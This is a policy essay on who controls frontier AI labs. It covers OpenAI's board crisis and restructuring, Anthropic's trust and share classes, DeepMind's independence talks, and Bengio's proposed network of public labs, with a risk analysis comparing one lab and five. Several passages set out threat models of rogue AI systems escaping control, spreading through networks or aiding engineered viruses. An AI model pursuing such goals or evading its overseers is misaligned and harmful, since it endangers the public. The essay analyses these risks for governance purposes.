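In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had the legal right to do so, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes what followed. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, whose shares were worth a great deal at the company's valuation of more than $80 billion. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

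Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). No one had outvoted the board, but if the employees had left, the directors would have kept control of a company with almost no one to build or study its models. The agreements about the charter did not help, because employees could resign without breaking a promise to put the mission first.

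Money may not be the only reason employees revolted. The board gave the public little explanation for dismissing Altman, and many employees may have been loyal to him or thought the decision was a bad one. The board might have kept more of their support if it had made its case well. But the staff would have lost a lot of money if the company had collapsed, which made them hard to persuade.

Gioino's article reports on a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, who think such arrangements tend to backfire. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights permanently,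 which the board had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who worried about safety are gone and Altman is still there. The two cases show that a board can lose its power to overrule investors the first time it uses it, but they can't establish a rule, and nobody knows what either company would have done if its directors had kept quiet.

### The conversion to a public benefit corporation

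OpenAI next tried to restructure, at first proposing that the nonprofit no longer oversee the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states, and either could have blocked the plan, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Investors had financial leverage over OpenAI, and Obsolete raised the question of whether the company now owed them $26.6 billion.

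The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. Whatever the size of its stake, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). State AG Report lists further commitments that Delaware secured, including that the company will put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests and give the attorney general advance notice of major governance changes.

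In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. As a simplified calculation, suppose OpenAI eventually pays out V dollars in total and the caps add up to C. Under the old terms, the Foundation would receive nothing until everyone else had reached their cap, and V − C after that. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35C, and above that point the old terms would have paid the Foundation more.

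If the caps totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure, a payout of $500 billion would bring the nonprofit $130 billion under the new terms and nothing under the old. A payout of $5 trillion would bring it $1.3 trillion under the new terms and $4 trillion under the old. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. By that expectation, the Foundation gave up the more valuable claim. A warrant makes up some of the difference by giving the Foundation more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

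Shares have an advantage over a claim on distant profits, because the Foundation can use the wealth much sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, made this argument when the conversion was complete, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AI could match people at most work. But the Foundation's wealth now rises and falls with the share price. If its safety committee stopped a release and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation.

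Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. When OpenAI converted, the exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised to have a second such director within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did try to in 2023, and Fried told Gioino that the current directors are hardly more constrained than they were, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon.

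### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left the board in 2018 and later founded a rival company, xAI. He sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He sought the removal of both men and more than $100 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he also sought to reverse the 2025 conversion.

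On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge immediately accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he did not grasp the full extent of the change until 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much sooner. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI also presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need major investors. Musk announced an appeal, and an antitrust question was still open at the time of the verdict.

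The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Such time limits make gradual change hard to challenge, because each step may look modest and the period for suing may be over by the time the overall direction is clear. Musk was also a competitor with obvious motives. Attorneys general matter because charities need a better guardian than a donor who has fallen out with them.

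### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014. Its founders then spent years trying to win back some independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, and had considered one used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

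DeepMind's founders had no legal control of the lab after they sold it to Google, unlike OpenAI's board, which had legal control but could not use it. Google also paid for DeepMind's staff and compute, so the founders could offer little in return for independence except a promise to keep working there. They could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's employees did two years later, but Google would have kept everything they had built.

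### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter. They founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation and later added a body of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold special Class T stock that lets them elect some of its directors. Anthropic has announced that the trustees now include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

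The Trust's designers allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and for never showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring, finding that the company's charter seemed to protect the Trust for as long as the Class T stock existed.

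Fried considers investors' power to remove the trustees a strength, because trustees who know about it will push the company in the direction they want but stop before they provoke a revolt like the one at OpenAI. This would probably make the Trust more durable, but it would also make the Trust least useful when safety is most expensive, since investors would then have the strongest reason to get rid of it.

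### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, published in October, describes five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* both explain these classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
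| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the total | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On special matters only | None |
| N | Google, Amazon and a charitable fund | None in general | Yes |

The percentages apply to general shareholder matters and to the directors whom the Trust does not elect. The public therefore can't outvote the founders, even if every other Class A holder votes with it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic told investors this arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

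The Trust has less power over Anthropic's board than the majority control that press reports often describe. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control. To replace Amodei over the founders' objections, the Trust would need a fourth vote from a director the founders had approved.

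Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Because the Trust formally controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The Trust's formal majority on the board therefore helps a founder hold a veto over the director on whom that majority depends.

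Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the employees' support. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. For now, a safety-minded outsider has to hope that the founders mean what they say. They left OpenAI together and have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which gives some reason for hope, but they also dropped the company's pledge to pause.

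Control of the votes doesn't remove every financial pressure either. Mowshowitz, citing a Wall Street Journal report, notes that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts. It owes $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the computing. Neither company has a general vote, but each can expect payment even if Anthropic's board decides that its next model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could survive a pause of some months, but a pause of several years would be hard to afford.

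The listing also changed the position of the staff, whose shares now have a daily price and can be sold easily once any restrictions on selling end. Employees who have sold enough may feel freer to object or leave, while the rest can see how a delayed release affects their savings. But a listed company also has to disclose more. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that this openness could matter as much as the formal structure.

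Anthropic's legal purpose is a weak substitute for an outside check. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in the prospectus, which also includes a statement that Anthropic can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and purpose, but the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot.

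### A lab with investors and no products

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was on the board that fired Altman. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its "one goal and one product" is a safe AI that surpasses human abilities. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that it raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. An investment by the chip maker Nvidia brought its total funding to $8 billion.

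Researchers at a company with no product don't have to worry about losing customers or meeting launch dates, which is the pressure that most troubles safety staff elsewhere. Investors have been generous to such labs. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 labs founded within two years that had together raised $23 billion, although fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

But Safe Superintelligence still has shareholders, and its $32 billion valuation makes sense only if they expect it to earn far more one day. They may be more patient than Microsoft was in 2023, but if the money runs short or a rival gets close, they will have the usual reasons to want a product. Gioino reports that Sutskever chose not to set up anything like Anthropic's Trust, and that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, didn't set one up at her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, either. After 2023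 they had good reason to doubt that such a body could hold out against investors. Without one, the public has to rely on the founders and on whatever terms they agreed with their funders.

### Which safeguards would have held

If OpenAI had never issued shares, its employees would have had none to lose in November 2023. Some would have followed Altman anyway, but the board would have had a much better chance of keeping the rest. Issuing no shares is the most reliable way to keep investors from taking control, and LawZero has chosen it, but it is also the most expensive. OpenAI would have had to raise billions of dollars from donors or governments and compete for researchers with companies that could pay them in shares. A lab without shareholders can still lose its freedom through debts or long compute contracts, so it would have to avoid those too.

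OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that this would have left it a small research charity with little influence over the frontier, which would have belonged to Google and other companies with no charitable parent. Instead, a foundation with a duty to benefit humanity appoints the board of a leading AI company. Its stake was worth thousands of times LawZero's initial donations. Someone who thinks the frontier was going to advance regardless may reasonably prefer this outcome to a charity that kept its principles but had less influence. The case is weaker for someone who thinks OpenAI's success sped up the race. In either view, OpenAI's defenders are describing a rich foundation with real but untested powers, not independent control of the research.

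A lock on assets would have applied to the conversion, though it could not have kept the staff from walking out. British community interest companies have such a lock, which restricts them from transferring assets to private hands for less than full value. American charity law has a similar restriction, which mostly protects a charity's wealth. Delaware's conditions included fair treatment of the nonprofit in the conversion, and the nonprofit came away with $130 billion. To protect its purpose, OpenAI would have needed a stricter lock that stopped the nonprofit from trading away its claim to profits above the caps at any price. Investors would probably have offered less money on those terms, and OpenAI could not have fixed the structure if it had turned out to be a mistake.

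The only safeguard that visibly changed what OpenAI did was an outside body with the power to enforce its purpose. OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight, but two state attorneys general had the power to refuse, and the nonprofit kept its right to choose the board. They had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their consent for one transaction. They had no part in the decisions of November 2023, and state attorneys general are not equipped to judge whether a model is safe. Delaware's review took more than a year, which is a long time for a company that is raising money. A hostile official could also use this power to steer a lab's research or punish its leaders.

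A new lab could name such an enforcer in its founding documents, with the right to see internal safety findings and go to court over them. It would have to do this before taking investors' money. DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate after the sale, when Google had no need to agree.

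## Publicly funded research labs: a network or one shared lab

OpenAI used investors' money to buy compute. If governments paid for a lab's compute instead, the lab would have no shareholders to satisfy, but the governments could stop paying, as investors can. Bengio addressed this problem in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, two years before he launched LawZero. He proposed that several democracies fund several nonprofit labs, none of them run by a government. Many other proposals would put public money into one shared international lab, which supporters often call a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

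### Bengio's network of labs

Bengio calls the network a "plan B". In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the short post that announced his essay, he asked what would protect people if regulation was not foolproof. In the essay, he expects gaps because some countries may have weak rules, companies and armies may neglect safety to get ahead, and criminals will ignore the law. Any of them could release a rogue AI, Bengio's term for a powerful system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person gave it those goals.

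The labs' one mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI systems. Bengio doubts that people could defend themselves without AI's help against, for example, an AI that coordinates millions of computer viruses. The defenders would need AI at least as capable as the attacker. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such an AI won't go rogue itself, so the labs would have to study safe design as well as defence.

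Each lab would be an independent nonprofit in a different democracy. Governments would provide most of the money and help deploy the defences, but would not govern the labs. The labs would share their progress, including any discovery that makes AI more capable, only with one another, because a rogue AI with internet access could read whatever they published. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. If the labs found something safe and useful along the way, for example in medicine, they would pass it to universities or companies.

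An umbrella organisation would set governance and safety standards for all the labs, and might pool their compute and part of their funding. Bengio wants to link it to a global institution such as the United Nations. This link would give poorer countries some protection against a few rich ones holding all the power, and help the labs share safety methods with countries outside the network.

In August 2023 Bengio submitted a version of the plan to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US government. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposes that academic labs do open research on AI safety and on new ways to govern AI, while the network does classified research on countermeasures. He suggested a coalition of like-minded countries, "maybe Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

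Five Eyes would be an awkward host for the network. Its members already know how to share secrets, but the United States is far stronger in AI than the other four together. Bengio warns against placing all the labs under "a single strong-handed authority", and the American government could easily become one if it supplied most of the compute.

### Why neither companies nor governments should run them

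Bengio accepts that a for-profit lab could probably raise money faster, but he objects that it could get far ahead of everyone else by keeping its discoveries to itself. If it then lost control of its AI, nobody would have a system able to stop that AI. He wants the labs to keep pace with one another for the same reason.

A government has different temptations, such as using the labs' advances against foreign armies, foreign industries or its own political opponents. Democracies have also turned into dictatorships, so Bengio doesn't want any single country to hold the best systems. He thinks authoritarian governments are especially likely to handle AI badly, because a dictator acts too confidently on one reading of the world, while a democracy weighs several. That comparison is a little too favorable to democracies, since the United States, a democracy, built the atomic bomb in secret.

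He proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out dominance as a goal, with governance strong enough to enforce the agreement. He doesn't specify how enforcement would work. The umbrella organisation could deny shared compute and research to a lab that broke the rules, but this would be a weak threat to a country that had supplied most of the compute. The split of the budget would therefore matter as much as the wording of the agreement. If five countries each paid a fifth, the network could continue after losing one.

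Bengio's labs would be largely independent in the four respects. No company would fund or govern them, and they would build their own models, so they wouldn't need a company's permission to study one. Independence in publication is harder to secure, because the labs and their governments would decide together what stayed secret, and outsiders would have to trust them.

### CERN and the proposals that borrow its name

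CERN was founded in 1954. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, the largest contributor, has no more votes than Greece. The founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to make its results generally available. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal for an international AI lab, puts CERN's annual budget at $1.2 billion.

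CERN is an attractive model for sharing control, though particle physics is easier to share than AI. A government would gain little by seizing a particle accelerator, but a country that hosted the world's best AI system might be tempted to seize it. CERN can also publish its findings because they are of little use as weapons. Bengio's labs would adopt CERN's ban on military work, but they could not publish their findings as openly.

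RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five separate concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of the organisation's form or purpose. Even the number of sites varies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, applies the phrase to the International Computing and AI Network, a decentralised scheme in which partners around the world pool compute, data and talent. An essay for the London think tank Chatham House uses it for an organisation that might broker researchers' access to the companies' models so that they could compare the safety of different systems. Such a broker would address the hardest of the four aspects of independence without building a frontier model.

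In Europe the idea has mostly been an industrial one. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed that Europe pool its resources in a new European AI Research Council. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recounts her proposal in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* and followed with an institutional blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025). The blueprint proposes a lab to develop AI that people can trust, with a structure based on ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme managers have wide freedom to start and stop risky projects.

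A related report from the Centre for Future Generations proposes a lab with its researchers at one site and its computing at one to five others. Some work would be open and some secret, at several levels of security. Private companies could help fund the lab after rigorous screening and could build products on its foundational research. Participating governments and businesses would share the benefits. These terms would help attract money, but they would also bring back some of the pressure Bengio wants to remove, because a company that has paid into a lab will want research it can sell.

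*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford, goes further and proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", build frontier AI together. According to the university's summary, a country can depend on frontier AI from the United States or China and lose some of its sovereignty, or do without it and fall behind its peers. Joint development is a third choice. The blueprint finds that the bridge powers' existing, planned and readily available compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up after that would probably take significantly more investment.

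The blueprint also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 would include a Canadian who has moved to California, and a joint lab would have to persuade her to return. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations cites a less encouraging study, which places 55% of top AI talent in the United States and Britain. The Centre suggests hiring well-known scientists first so that others will follow, as the British and American AI safety institutes did with Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

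### What the critics say

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the realistic versions of a shared lab would do little for safety. The versions that would do a lot, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the companies, are probably unachievable. A paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and two colleagues at a Canadian think tank gives this some support. According to PYMNTS' summary, they explore a joint lab for a world in which nations might embrace ambitious coordination, which nations have not yet done.

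The critique's preferred alternative is a treaty that sets red lines now, followed by an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This preference rests on the view that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. If so, a new lab would add research, which is already in better supply. Bengio would answer that a treaty will have gaps and could only buy time to find a method for making superhuman AI safe, which nobody has yet. The two plans are compatible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation, inspection and a non-proliferation treaty with a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. But ministers have limited time and political capital, and a new lab is easier to announce than a rule that a powerful country will resist.

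Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, likes the idea but says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that it has a low "policy readiness level", because nobody has written a detailed plan that companies and countries would have their own reasons to join. The European blueprint partly addresses this by offering its members a share of the benefits. Bengio's network has less to offer, because its rules forbid the military and economic advantages that governments usually pay for.

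Cost is another obstacle. A budget like CERN's would have covered a few training runs at 2025 prices. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* puts an allied frontier model project at about $500 billion, which is more than 400 years of CERN's budget and close to Anthropic's commitments for cloud computing. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, means a project that could compete with the leading companies. A lab that tests other people's models or develops safer training methods on small ones would need far less. Bengio's 2023 plan is one of the more expensive options, because its AI would have to be near the frontier to outmatch a rogue system.

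### One lab or five

Suppose that each lab has a 2% chance of a serious failure, such as creating a rogue AI or letting a thief take its best system, and that the failures are independent. One lab gives a 2% risk. For five, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

By this measure alone, a network is almost five times as dangerous. Bengio's case for a network depends on what happens after a failure, because he expects a rogue AI from one lab to face several good AIs that are at least as capable. If q is the probability that the other labs contain a failure, the chance of an uncontained failure is 9.6% × (1 − q), which is below 2% only if q is above 79%.

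| Number of labs | Chance that at least one fails | Containment needed to beat one lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 66% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 79% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 89% |

The required q is close to 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of labs, so it barely depends on the assumed 2% chance that a lab fails. Even if that chance were only 0.5%, the other four labs would still need to contain a failure about four times in five. Adding labs raises the requirement, so a network that can't count on containing failures would be safer with two or three labs than with ten.

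Whether four in five is realistic depends on the kind of attack. If a rogue AI spreads through computer networks, defenders with equally good AI could find the same weaknesses and close them. If it helps someone release an engineered virus, equally good AI may be of little use, because the defenders still have to make and distribute a vaccine while people fall ill. If a politician turns one country's lab against its rivals, the other labs would have comparable AI but no army.

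The labs' failures would also be correlated, because the labs would share methods. Suppose a quarter of each lab's 2% chance of failure comes from a flaw common to all five. The labs would then have a 0.5% chance of failing together, leaving nobody to contain the damage, and each would have another 1.5% chance of failing alone.

| Arrangement | Uncontained risk if q = 50% | If q = 80% | If q = 95% |
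|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Five independent labs | 4.8% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Five labs with a shared flaw | 4.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The shared flaw hardly moves the break-even point, because when labs fail together there are fewer separate failures. But it limits how much a network can gain, since the risk can't fall below 0.5% even with perfect containment. In practice sharing could do more harm than this, because a defensive AI built by the same methods as the rogue one might have the same weakness, which would lower q. Bengio wants the labs to try different approaches while telling each other everything, but their systems are likely to become more alike as they learn from one another.

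Five labs that split a budget could each train only a much smaller model than one lab could with the whole budget, and might be too weak to contain anything. If they instead pool their chips in one data centre, a single break-in or order from the host government can stop them all.

A single lab can have some internal redundancy. At CERN, separate teams run two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and in 2012 each team found the Higgs boson without relying on the other's data. Rival teams in one AI lab could similarly catch each other's scientific mistakes, though a government that seized the site would control both teams. A single lab can also concentrate its best people and its guards. If that halved its risk of failure from 2% to 1%, five labs with a 2% risk each would need to contain about nine in ten of their failures to match it.

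The analysis so far leaves out the AI companies, which is a large omission because the network exists to defend people against other developers' systems. If three companies each have a 5% chance of a catastrophic failure, as in the earlier racing example, the total risk with no public lab is 14%. If public labs can contain half of all failures, except that a single lab cannot contain its own, adding one lab lowers the total risk to 9%, and adding five lowers it to 11%. Five labs would be safer than none as long as they contained more than 37% of failures.

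So it is easier to justify a network over doing nothing than over one shared lab. The figures are invented, and nobody can measure q until there is something to contain. They also depend on the companies behaving the same whether or not public labs exist.

### Would public labs speed up the race?

The network may well change how the companies behave. Labs that build AI to outmatch rogue systems would be new frontier developers. Bengio expects them to make advances in AI capabilities and share them with each other. Those advances could leak, staff could take what they know to a company, and a visible success could persuade companies that a faster route is open. The labs' public mission may not prevent this, since OpenAI also began as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity.

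He has three protections in mind. The labs would have no products to sell, so they would gain nothing by being first to market. Secrecy would keep their capability advances from the companies. The ban on seeking dominance would remove the military reason to race. The first protection is the strongest because it doesn't depend on everyone behaving well. The second depends on security holding for years against well-funded spies, and each extra lab gives them another target.

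The third conflicts with the reasons governments give for wanting such labs. *Capability club*, which the European Council on Foreign Relations wrote ahead of India's AI summit in February 2026, urges the EU to lead a club that pools the costs of frontier AI so that its members can better challenge the technological dominance of the United States and China. The Oxford blueprint cites competitiveness as a reason, and the European one cites an industry that has fallen behind. A treasury that pays for any of these will expect an economic advantage. If it gets one, the public lab will have become another competitor in the AI race, backed by a government that can't go bankrupt.

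One solution is to choose research that doesn't need the largest models. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that middle powers bet on alternative approaches to AI, partly because a breakthrough could cut the cost. LawZero is making a bet of this kind, motivated by safety, with Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. If such research succeeded, the companies might move faster, but in Gan's model of the race this cancels only part of the benefit. The danger of speeding up the companies is much greater with a lab whose purpose is to catch up with the frontier.

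### Secrecy and accountability

Secret research by public bodies has a poor record of accountability, and the labs would be handling dangerous systems with public money. If their research were secret, taxpayers could not see whether the defences worked, outside scientists could not point out mistakes, and officials could hide an embarrassing failure by classifying it. Nobody outside the network could search for unpublished results, as Oostrom did with drug trials.

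Bengio's reply relies partly on the network's structure. Scientists in five countries would see each other's work, and a lab in Ottawa would have little reason to protect one in London that had made an error. That is better than one national programme checking itself, but the labs would all depend on the network's reputation for their funding, so they might agree to keep a serious failure quiet.

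The division of research that Bengio proposed in his advice to the US government helps more. If academic labs do the general research on AI safety in public, only countermeasures need to be secret, because an attacker could use the details. Some research would be hard to classify this way. A method for detecting deception in an AI system is ordinary safety research, but knowing how it works could also help a rogue AI. When officials are unsure, they will usually choose secrecy, because they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for a missed discovery. Bengio's plan therefore needs a rule that research is open by default, and reviewers from outside the labs with clearance to read everything and the right to report failures to parliaments.

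### Rivals outside the club

If a group of democracies ran a secret AI programme with help from their security services, it would look much like a weapons programme to China. An AI that can find and fix every weakness in a country's computer networks can also break into them. The labs could promise never to seek dominance, but China could not verify that promise while the research stayed classified. It might respond by starting a similar programme with fewer precautions.

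Bengio told the American committee that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China on common standards for managing AI risk, including a commitment not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's governments and economies. Other countries would join once the United States and China had agreed. The network would look less threatening if it followed such an agreement. His essay adds the link to the United Nations and a plan to share some safety methods with every country, including undemocratic ones.

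*Global Public Benefit AI Lab* takes its main inspiration from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was in place, and an arms race followed. The United States and China have since reached a narrower agreement on AI. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), they agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. They could agree to this without showing each other any research, but an agreement about the purpose of secret laboratories would need inspectors.

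Inviting China into the labs would remove one cause of suspicion, but it would give an authoritarian government access to the methods that Bengio most wants to protect from misuse. He chose to keep China out and negotiate with it separately. That seems the better choice for classified defensive work, but there is much less reason to exclude anyone from open research on AI safety.

### Middle powers and what governments have taken up

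The countries most interested in pooling resources are the ones that can't compete alone. The Korea Times puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13.

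In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, which gave other countries a further reason to build their own frontier AI. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) writes that Washington acted out of concern for domestic cybersecurity and cut off its allies without seriously considering them. He thinks negotiating secure access to American models is still the best plan. But he concludes that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system, and he doubts that middle powers are set up to build one.

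Their weakness also concerned the AI policy specialists who met in Ottawa that month. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes one policy adviser who said that if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and who saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant said that staff at the leading American companies did not trust their own government and so wanted middle powers to step in. In the same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

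Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers pool money for AI safety research institutes and share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These governments would also make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. Companies would have a reason to comply even if the US government required nothing of them, because India, Japan, Brazil and the EU have so many customers. But the threat of losing access depends on the members staying united, and a government whose businesses rely on an American model will hesitate to ban it.

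Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that countries pool the capabilities that need scale while each keeps control of how it uses AI. The proposal is about industry and critical infrastructure, but the same arrangement would suit Bengio's network, with shared compute and separate labs. Others doubt that safety advocates should be asking middle powers for this. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* argues that scarce talent and money would do more good in a country's wider AI strategy, and that loud campaigns to constrain the United States from outside have made it reject international governance more firmly. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht likewise wants advocates to start from each country's national interest. Ministers may find that approach easier to fund, but Bengio's rules were meant to keep national interest from driving the labs' work.

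Governments have so far agreed mainly on tests and standards. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders signed. The signatories asked for independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. They did not ask for a joint lab. The call isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

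In Paris on 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed a declaration with LawZero and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress test results. The arrangement pools some of the knowledge that Bengio's labs would have shared, but it is open to everyone and the companies helped to write its terms.

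Britain has preferred to work through its AI Security Institute. In April its technology secretary said it would cooperate on AI security with France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In November it signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which commits the two countries to explore cooperation on compute and to strengthen the exchange of testing methods. The statement also includes joint development of AI for defence, so the first steps towards pooling already include the military aims that Bengio wanted to exclude.

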